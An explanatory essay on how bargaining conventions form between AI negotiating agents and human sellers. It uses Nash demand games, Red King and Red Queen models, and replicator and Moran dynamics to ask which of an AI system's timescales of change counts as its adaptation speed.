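# Which timescale counts as an AI system's adaptation speed when conventions form between AI agents and people

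## Conventions, bargaining and the ways an AI system can change

When the same kinds of buyers and sellers deal with each other repeatedly, they tend to settle into shared expectations about who gets how much. Mathematical models predict that the outcome depends partly on which side adapts faster. Companies have begun to use AI agents to negotiate for one side. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that writes to a supplier, reads the reply and agrees terms within limits people have set. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators on supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Companies can also give an agent a budget and some rules and let it buy software on Amazon's cloud marketplace, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026).

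A company's AI agent might buy packaging from a few hundred small firms, each with a human sales manager. A batch costs the seller 90 to make and is worth 100 to the company, so every order creates a gain of 10, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At a price of 94, the seller keeps 4 and the company 6. At 96, the shares are reversed. The two sides have to settle the price again with each new order.

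### Two stable ways to split 10

The usual model of this situation is the Nash demand game. Two parties each demand a share of a fixed resource. If the demands fit within the resource, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing (in some versions, a little). Suppose the only possible demands are 4 and 6. There are then four combinations, shown here with the company's payoff first and the seller's second.

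| | Seller demands 4 | Seller demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Company demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both of the unequal splits are stable, because neither side gains by changing its demand alone. If the company's agent demands 6, the seller gets 4 by demanding 4 and nothing by demanding 6. If the seller demands 4, the agent earns more by demanding 6 than 4. The same reasoning holds with the roles swapped, when the seller gets 6 and the company 4. The other two outcomes are unstable. When both demand 4, they leave 2 unclaimed, and either one could collect it by raising its demand. When both demand 6, either one would do better by demanding 4.

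The table gives no reason to expect one stable split over the other. Which one forms depends on how each side has been behaving. Suppose a fraction q of the sellers demand 6. The agent earns 4 for certain by demanding 4. By demanding 6, it earns 6 from the sellers who demand 4 and nothing from the rest, for an average of 6(1 − q). The two are equal when q is one third, so once more than a third of sellers demand 6, the agent does best to demand 4. Each time it does, another sales manager learns that demanding 6 works. The sellers face the same threshold.

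Real bargainers can also split evenly. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, studied versions of the game with a middle demand of 5, which makes 5–5 a third stable outcome. The two-demand game leaves out the even split, but both sides still want an agreement and each prefers a different one, which is what matters here.

### What makes a split a convention

A convention is a stable pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to, where another pattern would also have been stable. The idea owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book treated conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions and have more than one way to do so. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses greetings, a standard example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these would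 work as long as the group settles on one.

A 6–4 split fits Lewis's definition only loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis required that everyone have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and that each person want the others to keep conforming. The sellers in the packaging market would much rather have the other convention. A seller who demands 4 also gets 4 whether the company demands 6 or 4, so the seller has no particular wish for the company to keep demanding 6. Several later philosophers dropped these conditions for similar reasons, and the work on bargaining also uses the looser sense, which keeps Lewis's ideas that conventions are arbitrary and rest on self-reinforcing expectations.

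Real bargaining shows this arbitrariness. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes survey data from over 300 Indian villages on sharecropping, in which a labourer pays a landowner with part of the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were similar. The risk of a failed harvest helps to explain why people share crops at all, but it doesn't determine how much each side gets.

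If circumstances don't determine the split, accidents of history can. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed how, using a simulation in which agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 percent. Each agent remembered its recent opponents' demands, assumed the next opponent would behave like them, and chose the demand with the highest expected payoff. A small share of choices were random. Each agent also had a dark or light tag, which had no bearing on its abilities or on the game, but agents could remember dark and light opponents separately.

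From some random starting points, the whole population came to share equally. From another, after 225 periods, agents split evenly with their own kind, but dark agents demanded and got 70 from light agents. Every agent was doing the best it could given its memories. Light agents gave way because they had met demanding dark agents, and their giving way led dark agents to keep demanding. A population can therefore have one convention within groups and another between them solely because of what happened early on.

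### One convention for people, another for AI

"AI" can serve as a tag in this way. A sales manager who deals with both human buyers and software can keep separate expectations for the two, and may get 6 from one and 4 from the other for an identical batch.

There is some evidence that people already treat the AI label as meaningful. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, for ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, though every player was a person. In groups with both labels, the players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and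 the "AI" 2.4. It made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself or for a person, so a company that bargains through an AI agent might face the same disadvantage.

The gap barely changed over the ten rounds, so it is hard to read the experiment as a convention forming. It looks more like an expectation that people brought with them, and no actual AI system was there to confirm or contradict it. But the starting point matters a great deal in a game with two stable outcomes, and these results suggest that an AI buyer doesn't start from a neutral position. Other work is consistent with this. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people apply different norms to machines that decide how to split resources, but accept a machine's refusal of an offer as readily as a person's. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026)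 summarises earlier research which found that people expect an AI partner to cooperate about as much as a human would, yet cooperate with it less themselves and feel less guilt about exploiting it.

### Speed enters the picture

Starting points are only part of the story, because the two sides may respond to each other at different rates. Adaptation speed means how quickly a party's behaviour changes in response to the payoffs it receives from the other party. The models connect it to the final split in two opposite ways:

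- The Red King effect: the slower-adapting side is more likely to end up with the larger share.
- The Red Queen effect: the faster-adapting side is more likely to end up with the larger share.

Both names come from biology. The Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* has to keep running to stay in the same place, and biologists borrowed her name for the idea that species must evolve quickly to keep up with their rivals. In 2003 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann argued in *The Red King Effect* that evolving slowly can be an advantage between species that benefit each other. The University of Washington, where Bergstrom worked, illustrated the finding with ants that guard caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary secretion. Both species gain, and the open question is how much secretion the caterpillars provide. In the model, the species that evolves faster gives way sooner.

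O'Connor applied the same reasoning to groups of people. When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, the slower side is more likely to end up with 6. When the low demand is below 3, the faster side has the advantage. A forecast for the packaging market therefore depends on both the possible demands and the relative speed of the two parties. Speed has an intuitive meaning for the sales managers, who remember their last few deals and adjust, but its meaning is less clear for the agent.

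### What there is to change in an AI system

A language model is, in effect, a formula. It takes in text, converts it to numbers, combines those numbers with billions of others called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Training sets the weights by running the formula on huge numbers of examples and adjusting each weight slightly towards values that would have given a better result. Afterwards the developer usually fixes the weights and puts the model into service. The weights of such a frozen model stay the same however many messages it answers.

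The behaviour can still vary, because the output also depends on the context, which is all the text the model has been given at that moment. For the buying agent, this includes the company's instructions, the messages exchanged with this seller so far, and any documents that other software has inserted. A seller who writes "my costs went up 8% in March" changes the context, which may change the agent's next offer. The next conversation starts from the instructions alone, unless a program has saved something from the last one.

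Because weights are a file, a company can also run the same weights on many machines at once, with a separate context for each copy. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that Pactum, which supplies negotiation software to Walmart, said its system had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously. Human buyers would each bring different experience to that job, while copies of one model would all have the same weights. If one copy learns to make a concession during a conversation, the others are unaffected unless someone builds a way to pass it on, but a change to the shared weights can reach every copy on the same day.

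An AI system's behaviour can change in five main ways. The durations below are only orders of magnitude.

| Way of changing | What changes | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| In-context adaptation | The text in front of one copy, with the weights unchanged | Seconds to hours, within a conversation |
| Stored memory | Notes kept between conversations and put back into the context | Hours to weeks, from one conversation to the next |
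| Online learning | The weights of a deployed model, updated repeatedly from its current use | Hours to days per update |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through separate further training on chosen data before redeployment | Days to weeks |
| New release | The whole model, when the developer replaces it with another version | Months |

An agent may change in several of these ways at once, and it isn't always obvious from outside which ones. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, describes its product in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍's Chinese-language write-up of an interview. Lio's agent proposes a move in each round of a negotiation, a person checks it, and the agent gradually learns the buying firm's preferences and limits from the feedback. Feedback saved as notes could alter the agent's behaviour in the next negotiation, whereas feedback collected as fine-tuning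 examples has no effect until somebody runs the training. A purchasing manager can also rewrite the agent's instructions, which changes the context of every copy within minutes, although the manager, rather than the agent, has then done the learning.

Suppose the packaging company uses a frozen model with no stored memory. A stubborn seller may talk it down from 6 to 4 in ten minutes, but the next morning it opens at 6 again with every seller, and it will keep doing so until the company changes its instructions or replaces the model. The agent adapts about as fast as anyone could within a conversation but hardly at all across a few hundred orders, while the sales managers learn from each order. The bargaining models allow only one speed for each side, so the choice between these two speeds can decide whether the AI side counts as the fast one or the slow one.

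## What speed means in the Red King and Red Queen models

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann modelled two populations whose members meet in pairs, one from each. Each individual is either "generous", leaving most of the benefit to its partner, or "selfish", keeping most of it. A generous individual and a selfish one do well together, while two selfish ones get nothing. Individuals don't reason or plan. In each population, a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common, and the two populations differ only in how fast this happens.

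The equations for this process, the replicator dynamics, can describe learning as well as genetic evolution. Bruner notes in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that they apply to people who imitate successful others and to some kinds of individual trial-and-error learning. This is why a model of ants and caterpillars can also apply to a market.

### The equations and their multipliers

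The model requires a population on each side, so suppose that many companies buy packaging from many sellers. Each buyer and seller demands either a low amount L or a high amount H, where L + H = 10. Let x be the share of buyers who demand H, and y the share of sellers who do.

A buyer who demands Low always earns L. Demanding High succeeds only with the sellers who demand Low, a share 1 − y of the total, so it earns the buyer H(1 − y) on average.

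Under the replicator dynamics, the share of buyers demanding High changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between what High earns and what the average buyer earns. The average buyer earns xH(1 − y) + (1 − x)L. Subtracting this from H(1 − y) leaves (1 − x)[H(1 − y) − L]. The same steps give the sellers' equation. Bergstrom and Lachmann put a multiplier in front of each one, m for the first population and n for the second:

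- Buyers: dx/dt = m · x(1 − x) · [H(1 − y) − L]
- Sellers: dy/dt = n · y(1 − y) · [H(1 − x) − L]

The term in square brackets is what a party gains by demanding High instead of Low. High spreads when this gain is positive and dies out when it is negative. The term x(1 − x) is largest when buyers are evenly divided and falls to zero when they all behave alike, because there is then no other behaviour to copy.

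The multiplier sets how far a population moves in response to a given difference in payoff, and it doesn't affect which demand is better. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes m and n as measures of how responsive each population is to differences in success between strategies. O'Connor ran a version of the equations in discrete steps, where m = 3 means that the fast population updates three times for each update of the slow one.

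### One starting point, two outcomes

Suppose half of each side demands High at the start, and the buyers are three times as fast, so m = 3 and n = 1.

If the demands are 4 and 6, High earns 3 on average and Low earns 4, so both sides begin to move towards Low. The buyers' share changes at a rate of 3 × 0.25 × (−1) = −0.75, and the sellers' at −0.25. Soon fewer than a third of buyers demand High, which makes High the better choice for sellers, and the sellers start moving back towards it. About 47% of sellers still demand High at that point, which is more than enough to keep the buyers moving towards Low. In the end every buyer demands 4 and every seller demands 6, which is the Red King effect.

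If the demands are 2 and 8, High earns 4 on average at the start and Low earns 2. Both sides now move towards High, the buyers at a rate of 1.5 and the sellers at 0.5. Sellers do better with Low once more than three quarters of buyers demand High. The buyers reach that level when only about 55% of sellers demand High, so this time the sellers switch to Low and the buyers end up with 8, which is the Red Queen effect.

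The table follows both paths. Each row shows the state of the market when the fast buyers have reached a certain point.

| Demands 4 and 6: buyers demanding High | Demands 4 and 6: sellers demanding High | Demands 2 and 8: buyers demanding High | Demands 2 and 8: sellers demanding High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| 33% | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 51% |
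| 5% | 62% | 95% | 47% |
| 1% | 73% | 99% | 38% |

In both games, the fast side quickly adopts whichever demand does better against the other side's opening behaviour, and the slow side then adjusts to the result. Speed helps if the better response is to demand more and hurts if it is to accept less. *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (Max Planck Society, 2003) describes the same mechanism between species. The faster species loses out when most pairs are selfish on both sides, because it turns generous first, and gains when most are generous on both sides, because it turns selfish first.

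On the same account, selfish pairs may be more common than chance would produce. A species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most of its members may come from such places. When members of the two species come from different places and meet, both are therefore likely to be selfish, which favours the slower species.

### How speed bends the line between two basins

Other starting points can produce other winners. If 90% of buyers and 10% of sellers demand High at first, the buyers get the larger share however fast either side adapts. The effect of speed in these models is therefore measured across all starting points. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the market ends up at that convention.

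Each combination of x and y is a point in a square, with x along the bottom and y up the side. When buyers and sellers are equally fast, the line separating the two basins is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Each basin then fills half the square, and whichever side has more members demanding High at the start gets the larger share. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, treat the area of a basin as the probability of its outcome, which is reasonable when nothing is known about where the market starts.

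Unequal multipliers bend this line, but it always passes through the point where x and y both equal 1 − L/H. At that point, High and Low earn the same in both populations, so neither changes. Both x and y are one third when L is 4 and H is 6, and three quarters when L is 2 and H is 8.

Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, explain the effect by drawing a horizontal and a vertical line through this point, which cuts the square into four rectangles. In two of them, one side is above the threshold and the other is below it, so the two are already heading towards compatible demands and speed cannot change who wins. Speed matters in the other two rectangles. When both sides are above the threshold, they both move towards Low, and the faster side usually gets there first and ends up with less. When both are below it, they move towards High, and the faster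 side usually wins.

The overall direction depends on which of these two rectangles is larger. With demands of 4 and 6, the rectangle that favours the slow side covers 44% of the square and the one that favours the fast side covers 11%. With demands of 2 and 8, they cover 6% and 56%. The rectangles are the same size when the threshold is one half, which happens when H = 2L. In a market where the demands add to 10, the two-demand game therefore has a Red King effect when the low demand is above 3.33 and a Red Queen effect when it is below.

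The effect is moderate. If every starting point is equally likely and one side is three times as fast, the slow side wins about 56% of the time when the demands are 4 and 6, and the fast side wins about 59% of the time when they are 2 and 8. A greater difference in speed raises these figures only up to a limit. An extremely fast side settles on its best demand before the slow side has moved much. In the 4–6 game, it chooses Low whenever more than a third of the slow side demands High, which is true of two thirds of the starting points, so the slow side can never win more than about 67% of the time. The corresponding limit for the fast side in the 2–8 game is 75%. O'Connor gives the same general reason for the limit, which is that the line dividing the starting points by outcome is pinned to a fixed point and can bend only so far.

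### What else moves the turning point

Whether slower evolution helps depends on the payoff to two generous partners as well as on the gap between the two demands. In the payoffs that Bergstrom and Lachmann used, a selfish individual gets 2 from a generous partner, who gets 1, and two generous partners get k each. Veller and colleagues report that slower evolution is an advantage when k is above 1 and a disadvantage when it is below. At k = 1, the payoffs are those of the Nash demand game with H exactly twice L, so this is the same turning point.

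The value of k matters in real negotiations because two parties who both demand Low may divide what neither claimed. If a buyer and a seller each demand 4 and then split the remaining 2, each gets 5. This makes demanding Low more attractive and lowers the threshold from one third to one fifth. An extremely fast side would then give way from 80% of starting points instead of 67%. A habit of splitting the remainder when both sides concede would therefore strengthen the Red King effect.

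The number of players can determine whether the slower or faster species has the advantage. Gokhale and Traulsen compared pairs with groups of 20 in a game where one generous player is enough to produce the benefit. In both cases, one species evolved eight times as fast as the other. The slower species had the advantage in pairs, but the faster one did in groups of 20. In a large group, someone else will probably be generous, so being selfish is the better strategy unless nearly everyone already is.

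These rules assume that the two sides face the same payoffs. Gao and colleagues found that when payoffs differ, one side can have the larger basin even if both evolve at the same rate. The position of the resting point also no longer shows who benefits, so they had to estimate the basins by simulation. This seriously limits the rules' use in the packaging market, where a company with several hundred suppliers loses little when one deal fails, while a small firm may lose its biggest customer. A difference in speed could increase or reduce the larger company's advantage, but it wouldn't be the only reason for an unequal split.

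### O'Connor's simulations

The replicator dynamics treat each population as infinitely large and exclude chance. O'Connor tested whether the effects still occur with 10, 20 or 100 simulated agents in two groups. The agents could demand Low, 5 or High. Each agent chose its first demand at random, then chose whichever demand would have earned the most against the opponents it remembered. Instead of using a multiplier, O'Connor made one group smaller, which makes its members learn faster about the larger group.

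The slower-learning majority was more likely than the minority to end up with High when the Low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and less likely when it was 1 or 2. The turning point is lower than the 3.33 of the two-demand game because the middle demand makes High riskier. High succeeds only against opponents who demand Low, which is a third of the time if they make the three demands equally often. High then earns 7/3 (about 2.3) on average when the Low demand is 3, less than the certain 3 from demanding Low. When the Low demand is 2, High earns 8/3 (about 2.7), more than the certain 2.

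The Red King effect was stronger than the Red Queen effect. In some of the simulations with a Low demand of 4.5, the majority was almost certain to get the larger share, so the limit in the replicator equations does not apply to these agents. The Red Queen effect stayed weak because the demands are further apart in the games that produce it, and a wider gap makes both groups more likely to settle on an even split. With a Low demand of 2, the even split was always the most common result.

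Risk aversion can turn a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect. O'Connor's risk-averse agents valued an amount z at 3 ln(z + 1), so each extra unit was worth less to them than the one before. Against opponents who make the three demands equally often, a guaranteed 2 is worth about 3.3 to these agents, while a one-in-three chance of 8 is worth only about 2.2. The fast learners therefore moved towards Low, and the Red Queen effect at a Low demand of 2 became a Red King effect. Risk aversion also turned a small Red Queen effect into a Red King effect in a game with nine possible demands, from 1 to 9.

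Initial expectations also affected which group gained the advantage. In another set of simulations, some agents demanded High the first time they met someone from the other group. As this became more common, the majority's chance of getting the larger share in the game with a Low demand of 3 rose from 20% to about 85%. With a Low demand of 2, the Red Queen effect turned into a Red King effect, because a group that learns quickly from aggressive opponents learns to give in to them.

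In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) found a similar pattern in the hawk–dove game, where two aggressive players can harm each other. Majorities had the advantage when conflict was very harmful, and minorities when it was mild. More aggression at the start also helped majorities. This is consistent with the threshold argument, because the more harm a clash does, the fewer aggressive opponents it takes to make backing down worthwhile, and the more often the quicker side backs down.

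The packaging sellers may well be more cautious than the company, since each order matters more to them. If so, the faster side could lose out even in a game where the standard payoffs would favour it. To predict the split, we need to know how each side values a failed deal and what both expect when they begin, as well as which side is faster.

### Speed as responsiveness to payoffs

So far, speed has been either a multiplier on an equation or a consequence of group size. Bruner's work connects the two. In a population with a minority of 20% and a majority of 80%, members of the minority have 80% of their encounters with the other group, while members of the majority have only 20%. How someone treats the other group therefore affects their earnings four times as much if they belong to the minority. Under the replicator dynamics, larger differences in earnings produce faster change, so the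 minority adapts faster even though its members learn in the same way as everyone else.

Bruner then replaced the replicator dynamics with myopic best response, and the effect disappeared. Under this rule, individuals who reconsider their behaviour switch to whichever demand is best against the other group's current behaviour. They switch whether the better demand earns 0.1 more or 3 more. As O'Connor explains, the payoff no longer affects the rate of change, so both groups adapt equally fast. The effect does occur under three other standard learning rules, where more successful behaviour spreads faster.

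The result depends on how many people in each group reconsider at once. Bruner adds that the effect would return if the same number from each group switched to their best response at each step. With 20 people in the minority and 80 in the majority, picking ten from each group would update half of the minority but only an eighth of the majority. The minority would again be faster, this time because a larger share of its members act on what they see.

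O'Connor found the effect even though her agents also choose a best response and ignore how much better it is than the alternatives. The effect appears because they respond to their memories instead of the other group's current behaviour, and those memories go out of date at different rates.

In a hypothetical simulation of 20 agents, four belong to the minority, and each agent remembers its last ten encounters with the other group. A minority agent meets someone from the majority in 16 out of 19 games, so it replaces its whole memory of them in about 12 games. A majority agent meets someone from the minority in only 4 out of 19 games, so it needs about 48 games to do the same. If the minority changes its behaviour, majority agents therefore keep acting on old evidence about four times as long as minority agents would after a change by the majority. Majority agents adapt slowly because they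 rarely meet the minority, even though each one responds fully to the evidence it has.

Adaptation speed covers both how often a party learns what its demands earn against the other side and how strongly its later demands depend on what it has learned. Other changes in its demands don't count. A buyer that picks a new demand at random every morning has an adaptation speed of zero. So does a buyer that lowers its demands because the price of paper has risen, regardless of how sellers react.

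In the packaging market, a single round of orders gives the company several hundred new observations of how sellers respond, while each seller gets one new observation of the company. The company therefore has far more opportunity to adapt, but it is the faster side only if those observations change what its agent demands later. Bergstrom and Lachmann's multiplier combines all of this into a single number. Veller and colleagues point out that the number has no clear biological meaning, and a difference in generation time, selection strength, memory length or group size could produce it.

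## The separate quantities that make a population fast or slow

A group of buyers might be fast because its members rethink their demands every week, because they are quick to copy whoever is earning more, or because there are so many of them that bad habits rarely catch on by luck. Bergstrom and Lachmann's multiplier does not distinguish between these. Veller and colleagues modelled them separately and found that they have different effects on who gets the larger share. An AI system can be quick in one respect and slow in another, so the differences matter for deciding which side of a market is faster.

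### A market that changes one member at a time

Their model has a limited number of individuals on each side and leaves room for chance. Suppose there are 50 buyers and 50 sellers, each with a current demand. Time passes in small steps, and each step goes as follows:

1. Every buyer earns the average payoff that its demand brings against the sellers' current demands, and every seller does the same against the buyers.
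2. A random draw picks one of the two sides. When the sides are the same size, the one that renews its members twice as quickly comes up twice as often.
3. Two more draws pick a member of that side to imitate and a member to do the imitating. Higher earners are more likely to be the example, but everyone is equally likely to be the imitator, who takes over the other's demand.
4. Occasionally the imitation goes wrong, and the imitator adopts the opposite demand.

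Biologists know this as the Moran process and think of the third step as a birth and a death. Other researchers have used it to model people who copy their more successful peers, which is the reading that suits the packaging market. It has four quantities that can make one side faster than the other:

- Generation time is how long it takes, on average, for each member of a side to have one opportunity to change.
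- Mutation rate is how often a member adopts a demand other than the one it was copying.
- Selection strength, written w, is how much a higher payoff raises the chance that others will copy it. This chance is proportional to 1 + w × payoff. When w is 0.05, imitators are 10% more likely to copy someone who earns 2 than someone who earns nothing. When w is 0.5, they are twice as likely.
- Population size is the number of individuals on a side.

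Population size matters because chance has more influence in small groups. Suppose w is 0.05 and one member makes a demand that earns nothing, while everyone else earns 1. The bad demand will still spread through a whole side of 25 about 2% of the time, but through a side of 250 only about once in four million attempts. A larger side therefore counts as faster in this model because it follows its payoffs more reliably.

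### Who gains from each kind of speed

Veller and colleagues gave the two sides different values of one quantity at a time and kept the other three equal. For example, one side had ten times the other's generation time, or a tenth of the other's selection strength. For every possible starting point, they then calculated which side was ahead after 50 generations and after 50,000.

They did this for antagonistic and mutualistic games. In an antagonistic game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as with a parasite and its host. One side does well when the two strategies match and the other when they differ, so the losing side always has a reason to switch. The mutualistic game comes from Bergstrom and Lachmann's work, and k is what each side earns when both are generous. The simulations used a small k of 0.5 and a large k of 1.5. The exact dividing line between small and large is 1/(1 + w),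 slightly below 1.

The table shows which side gains from a difference in each quantity in the short run and in the long run. The long-run results apply when mutations are rare.

| Source of speed | Antagonistic game | Mutualistic game, small k | Mutualistic game, large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generation time | Fast, then fast | Fast, then neither | Slow, then neither |
| Higher mutation rate | Neither, then fast | Neither, then neither | Neither, then neither |
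| Stronger selection | Fast, then fast | Fast, then slow | Slow, then fast |
| Larger population | Fast, then fast | Fast, then slow | Slow, then fast |

In antagonistic games, being faster never hurts. Bargaining over packaging is a mutualistic game, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. In such games, the short-run results match Bergstrom and Lachmann's, and selection strength has the biggest effect. Mutation rate has almost no effect, because a market reaches a convention long before a few stray demands can make a difference.

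### Higher stakes as a source of speed

Selection strength is also the easiest of the four to recognise in a real market. The side with more at stake adapts faster, because the formula multiplies w by the payoff. Tripling the value of every order to the sellers has the same effect as tripling their w.

In an antagonistic game, this is an advantage. Veller and colleagues connect it to an old observation in biology that a rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. In bargaining, though, the side with more to lose may give in sooner.

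*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) applies this idea to the order of authors' names on scientific papers. In the model, a junior and a senior researcher each favour one of two rules before they work together. One rule puts whoever contributed more first, and the other always puts the junior researcher first. The collaboration fails only if each insists on the rule that suits them better. When the senior researcher is likely to contribute more, the senior researcher loses more if the collaboration fails, so senior researchers adapt faster and the rule that favours juniors is more likely to become the convention. When juniors are likely to contribute more, the result is the opposite.

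The same thing could happen to a small packaging firm that depends on one large customer. But it isn't always obvious who has more at stake. Handfield and Zollman note that junior researchers have less secure jobs, which should put them under more pressure, while senior researchers may have more collaborations to protect and fewer ways out of academia. They leave the balance between these pressures as an empirical question whose answer may vary by field.

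A group that would benefit from adapting slowly can't count on its members to do so. Veller and colleagues note that slowness can be good for a population even while its faster members do better than the rest. If most buyers are demanding 6, a seller who drops to 4 today gets orders that sellers holding out for 6 miss. The sellers might all have got 6 eventually by holding out together, but each has a reason to give in first.

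### Why the advantage changes sides in the long run

In the short run, the market settles into whichever convention is easier to reach from its starting point. In the long run, accidents can move it from that convention to the other. After enough of these moves, the starting point no longer matters, and the side whose preferred convention lasts longer does better.

Generation time does not change the share of time the market spends in each convention at this stage, because its effects cancel. Suppose buyers reconsider their demands ten times as often as sellers. When both sides are demanding High, the buyers will usually concede first, which creates the convention that favours sellers. But they are also ten times as likely to drift back out of that convention by accident. The convention therefore starts and ends more often, and the market spends the same share of its time in it. The effects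 of a higher mutation rate cancel in the same way.

Selection strength doesn't cancel, because stronger selection makes accidental changes that lower payoffs much less likely to spread but makes changes that raise payoffs only a little more likely to spread. Its effect therefore depends on which kind of change usually ends a convention.

Suppose the possible demands are 4 and 6, and by convention buyers get 6 and sellers get 4. This convention could end if buyers drifted down to 4, losing 2 per deal, or if sellers drifted up to 6, losing the 4 they were earning. Buyers would lose less by drifting, so their drift is more likely to spread. But if buyers respond strongly to payoffs, they will rarely copy another buyer who has given up 2 for nothing, and their convention will last. The side under stronger selection therefore does better in the long run, even though it was more likely to lose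 in the short run.

With demands of 2 and 8, the other side loses less by deviating accidentally. Buyers getting 8 would lose 6 by dropping to 2, while sellers getting 2 would lose only 2 by demanding 8. The convention usually ends when the losing side makes unreasonable demands for long enough that the winners give way. A side that gives little weight to its payoffs is more likely to do that, so weaker selection becomes the advantage. These two markets correspond to the large-k and small-k columns of the table.

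Small differences in selection strength can matter a lot. In one example from Veller and colleagues, each side has 100 members and a selection strength of 0.15, so the market spends equal time in each convention. When k is 1.5, raising one side's selection strength to 0.16 increases the ratio of time spent in its preferred convention to time spent in the other by 35%, which changes an even split to roughly 57 to 43. When k is 0.8, the same change reduces the ratio by 30%. Both effects are larger than those of varying mutation rates and generation times across ten orders of magnitude.

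The 35% comes mostly from a change in how often accidents spread. At a selection strength of 0.15, one member who gives up the larger share has about a 1.6 in 10,000 chance of eventually bringing the whole side down to the lower demand, compared with about 1.2 in 10,000 at 0.16.

Frequent mutations can undo the reversal. In another simulation with a large k and very rare mutations, the side under weaker selection spent 32% of the time around its preferred convention and 64% around the other. With mutations a hundred times as common, the figures were 46% and 35%, so that side's preferred convention was again the more common one. This may be because frequent mutations keep pushing the market away from its conventions, so it spends more time approaching one, as it does in the short run.

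### The long run may never arrive

These long-run results are useful only if the market reaches the long run. With 50 members on each side and a selection strength of 0.05, Veller and colleagues put its start at about 1,000 to 10,000 generations in the mutualistic game. If every packaging firm reconsidered its price once a month, even 1,000 generations would take 83 years.

Larger markets take far longer to leave a convention, because a whole side has to adopt a demand that earns less than its old one, and the chance of this shrinks rapidly as the side grows. When selection is strong (Nw above 1), the waiting time is roughly proportional to e^(Nw)/(Nw), where N is the number of members on a side and w is the selection strength. If w is 0.15, a market with 200 members on each side would take about 1.6 million times as long as one with 100. This delay doesn't arise in antagonistic games, because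 every change in them is an improvement for the side that makes it.

The short-run results are therefore the relevant ones for a few hundred packaging firms that pay close attention to their earnings. The market will settle into a convention and probably stay there until something outside the model disturbs it. The long run could matter more in a trade made up of many small, separate markets, or among firms that barely respond to differences in payoff.

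The reversal may also depend on having only two possible demands. In a preliminary study, Veller and colleagues let each side choose any amount, so that populations could move gradually from one convention to the next. The faster side had the advantage in both the short and long run when each side's payoff depended mostly on its own demand, as in a price negotiation, and the slower side did when it depended mostly on the other side's choice. Selection strength and population size were again the main causes of the long-run effects.

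### How often the two sides meet

In this model, everyone deals only with the other side, and both sides do so equally often. In Bruner's work, the 20% minority was faster because its members met the other group four times as often as majority members did.

People often prefer to deal with their own group. Bruner added this preference by cutting everyone's chance of meeting an outsider by a fifth, which left the ratio at four to one. Minority members then meet the majority 64% of the time, and majority members meet the minority 16% of the time. Both groups learn about each other more slowly than they would without the preference.

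Under the replicator dynamics, the path a market follows depends on the ratio of the two sides' speeds, and this ratio can affect which side gets the larger share. Slowing both sides equally doesn't change the path, but the convention takes longer to form.

Bruner treats the smaller group as faster, while Veller and colleagues treat the larger population as faster. The claims are compatible because they concern different effects of size. A small group is more exposed to luck, which makes it less responsive to payoffs. In a mixed population, it also meets outsiders more often, which makes it more responsive. Telling which side is faster therefore requires knowing who deals with whom as well as how many members each side has.

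Unequal contact can hurt a minority even if it learns no faster than the majority. O'Connor and Hannah Rubin developed a model in which people bargain with fixed partners in a network and occasionally switch to the best reply to their partners' current demands. Minority members have more partners in the other group, on average, because there are fewer of them to share the connections between the groups.

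Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6 and the partners begin by choosing at random. Someone with one partner does best to demand 6 when that partner demands 4, which happens a third of the time. Someone with two partners does best to demand 6 only when both demand 4, which happens a ninth of the time. The minority therefore starts out with lower demands, and the majority learns to expect them.

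### How much of the past each side remembers

Speed can also depend on how many past deals a party takes into account. The best-known result on this comes from Peyton Young's 1993 bargaining model, a forerunner of the simulation with dark and light agents. Agastya (1994) describes the model in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*. Two randomly drawn players, one from each side, play the Nash demand game and choose from many finely spaced demands. As in the later simulation, players choose the best demand against past behaviour and occasionally make a mistake, but they judge past behaviour from a random sample of everyone's recent deals instead of their own memories.

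Without mistakes, any division can become a convention and last forever. Rare mistakes occasionally move the market between conventions, but it spends most of its time in the one hardest to dislodge. Young proved that this convention favours the side with the larger samples.

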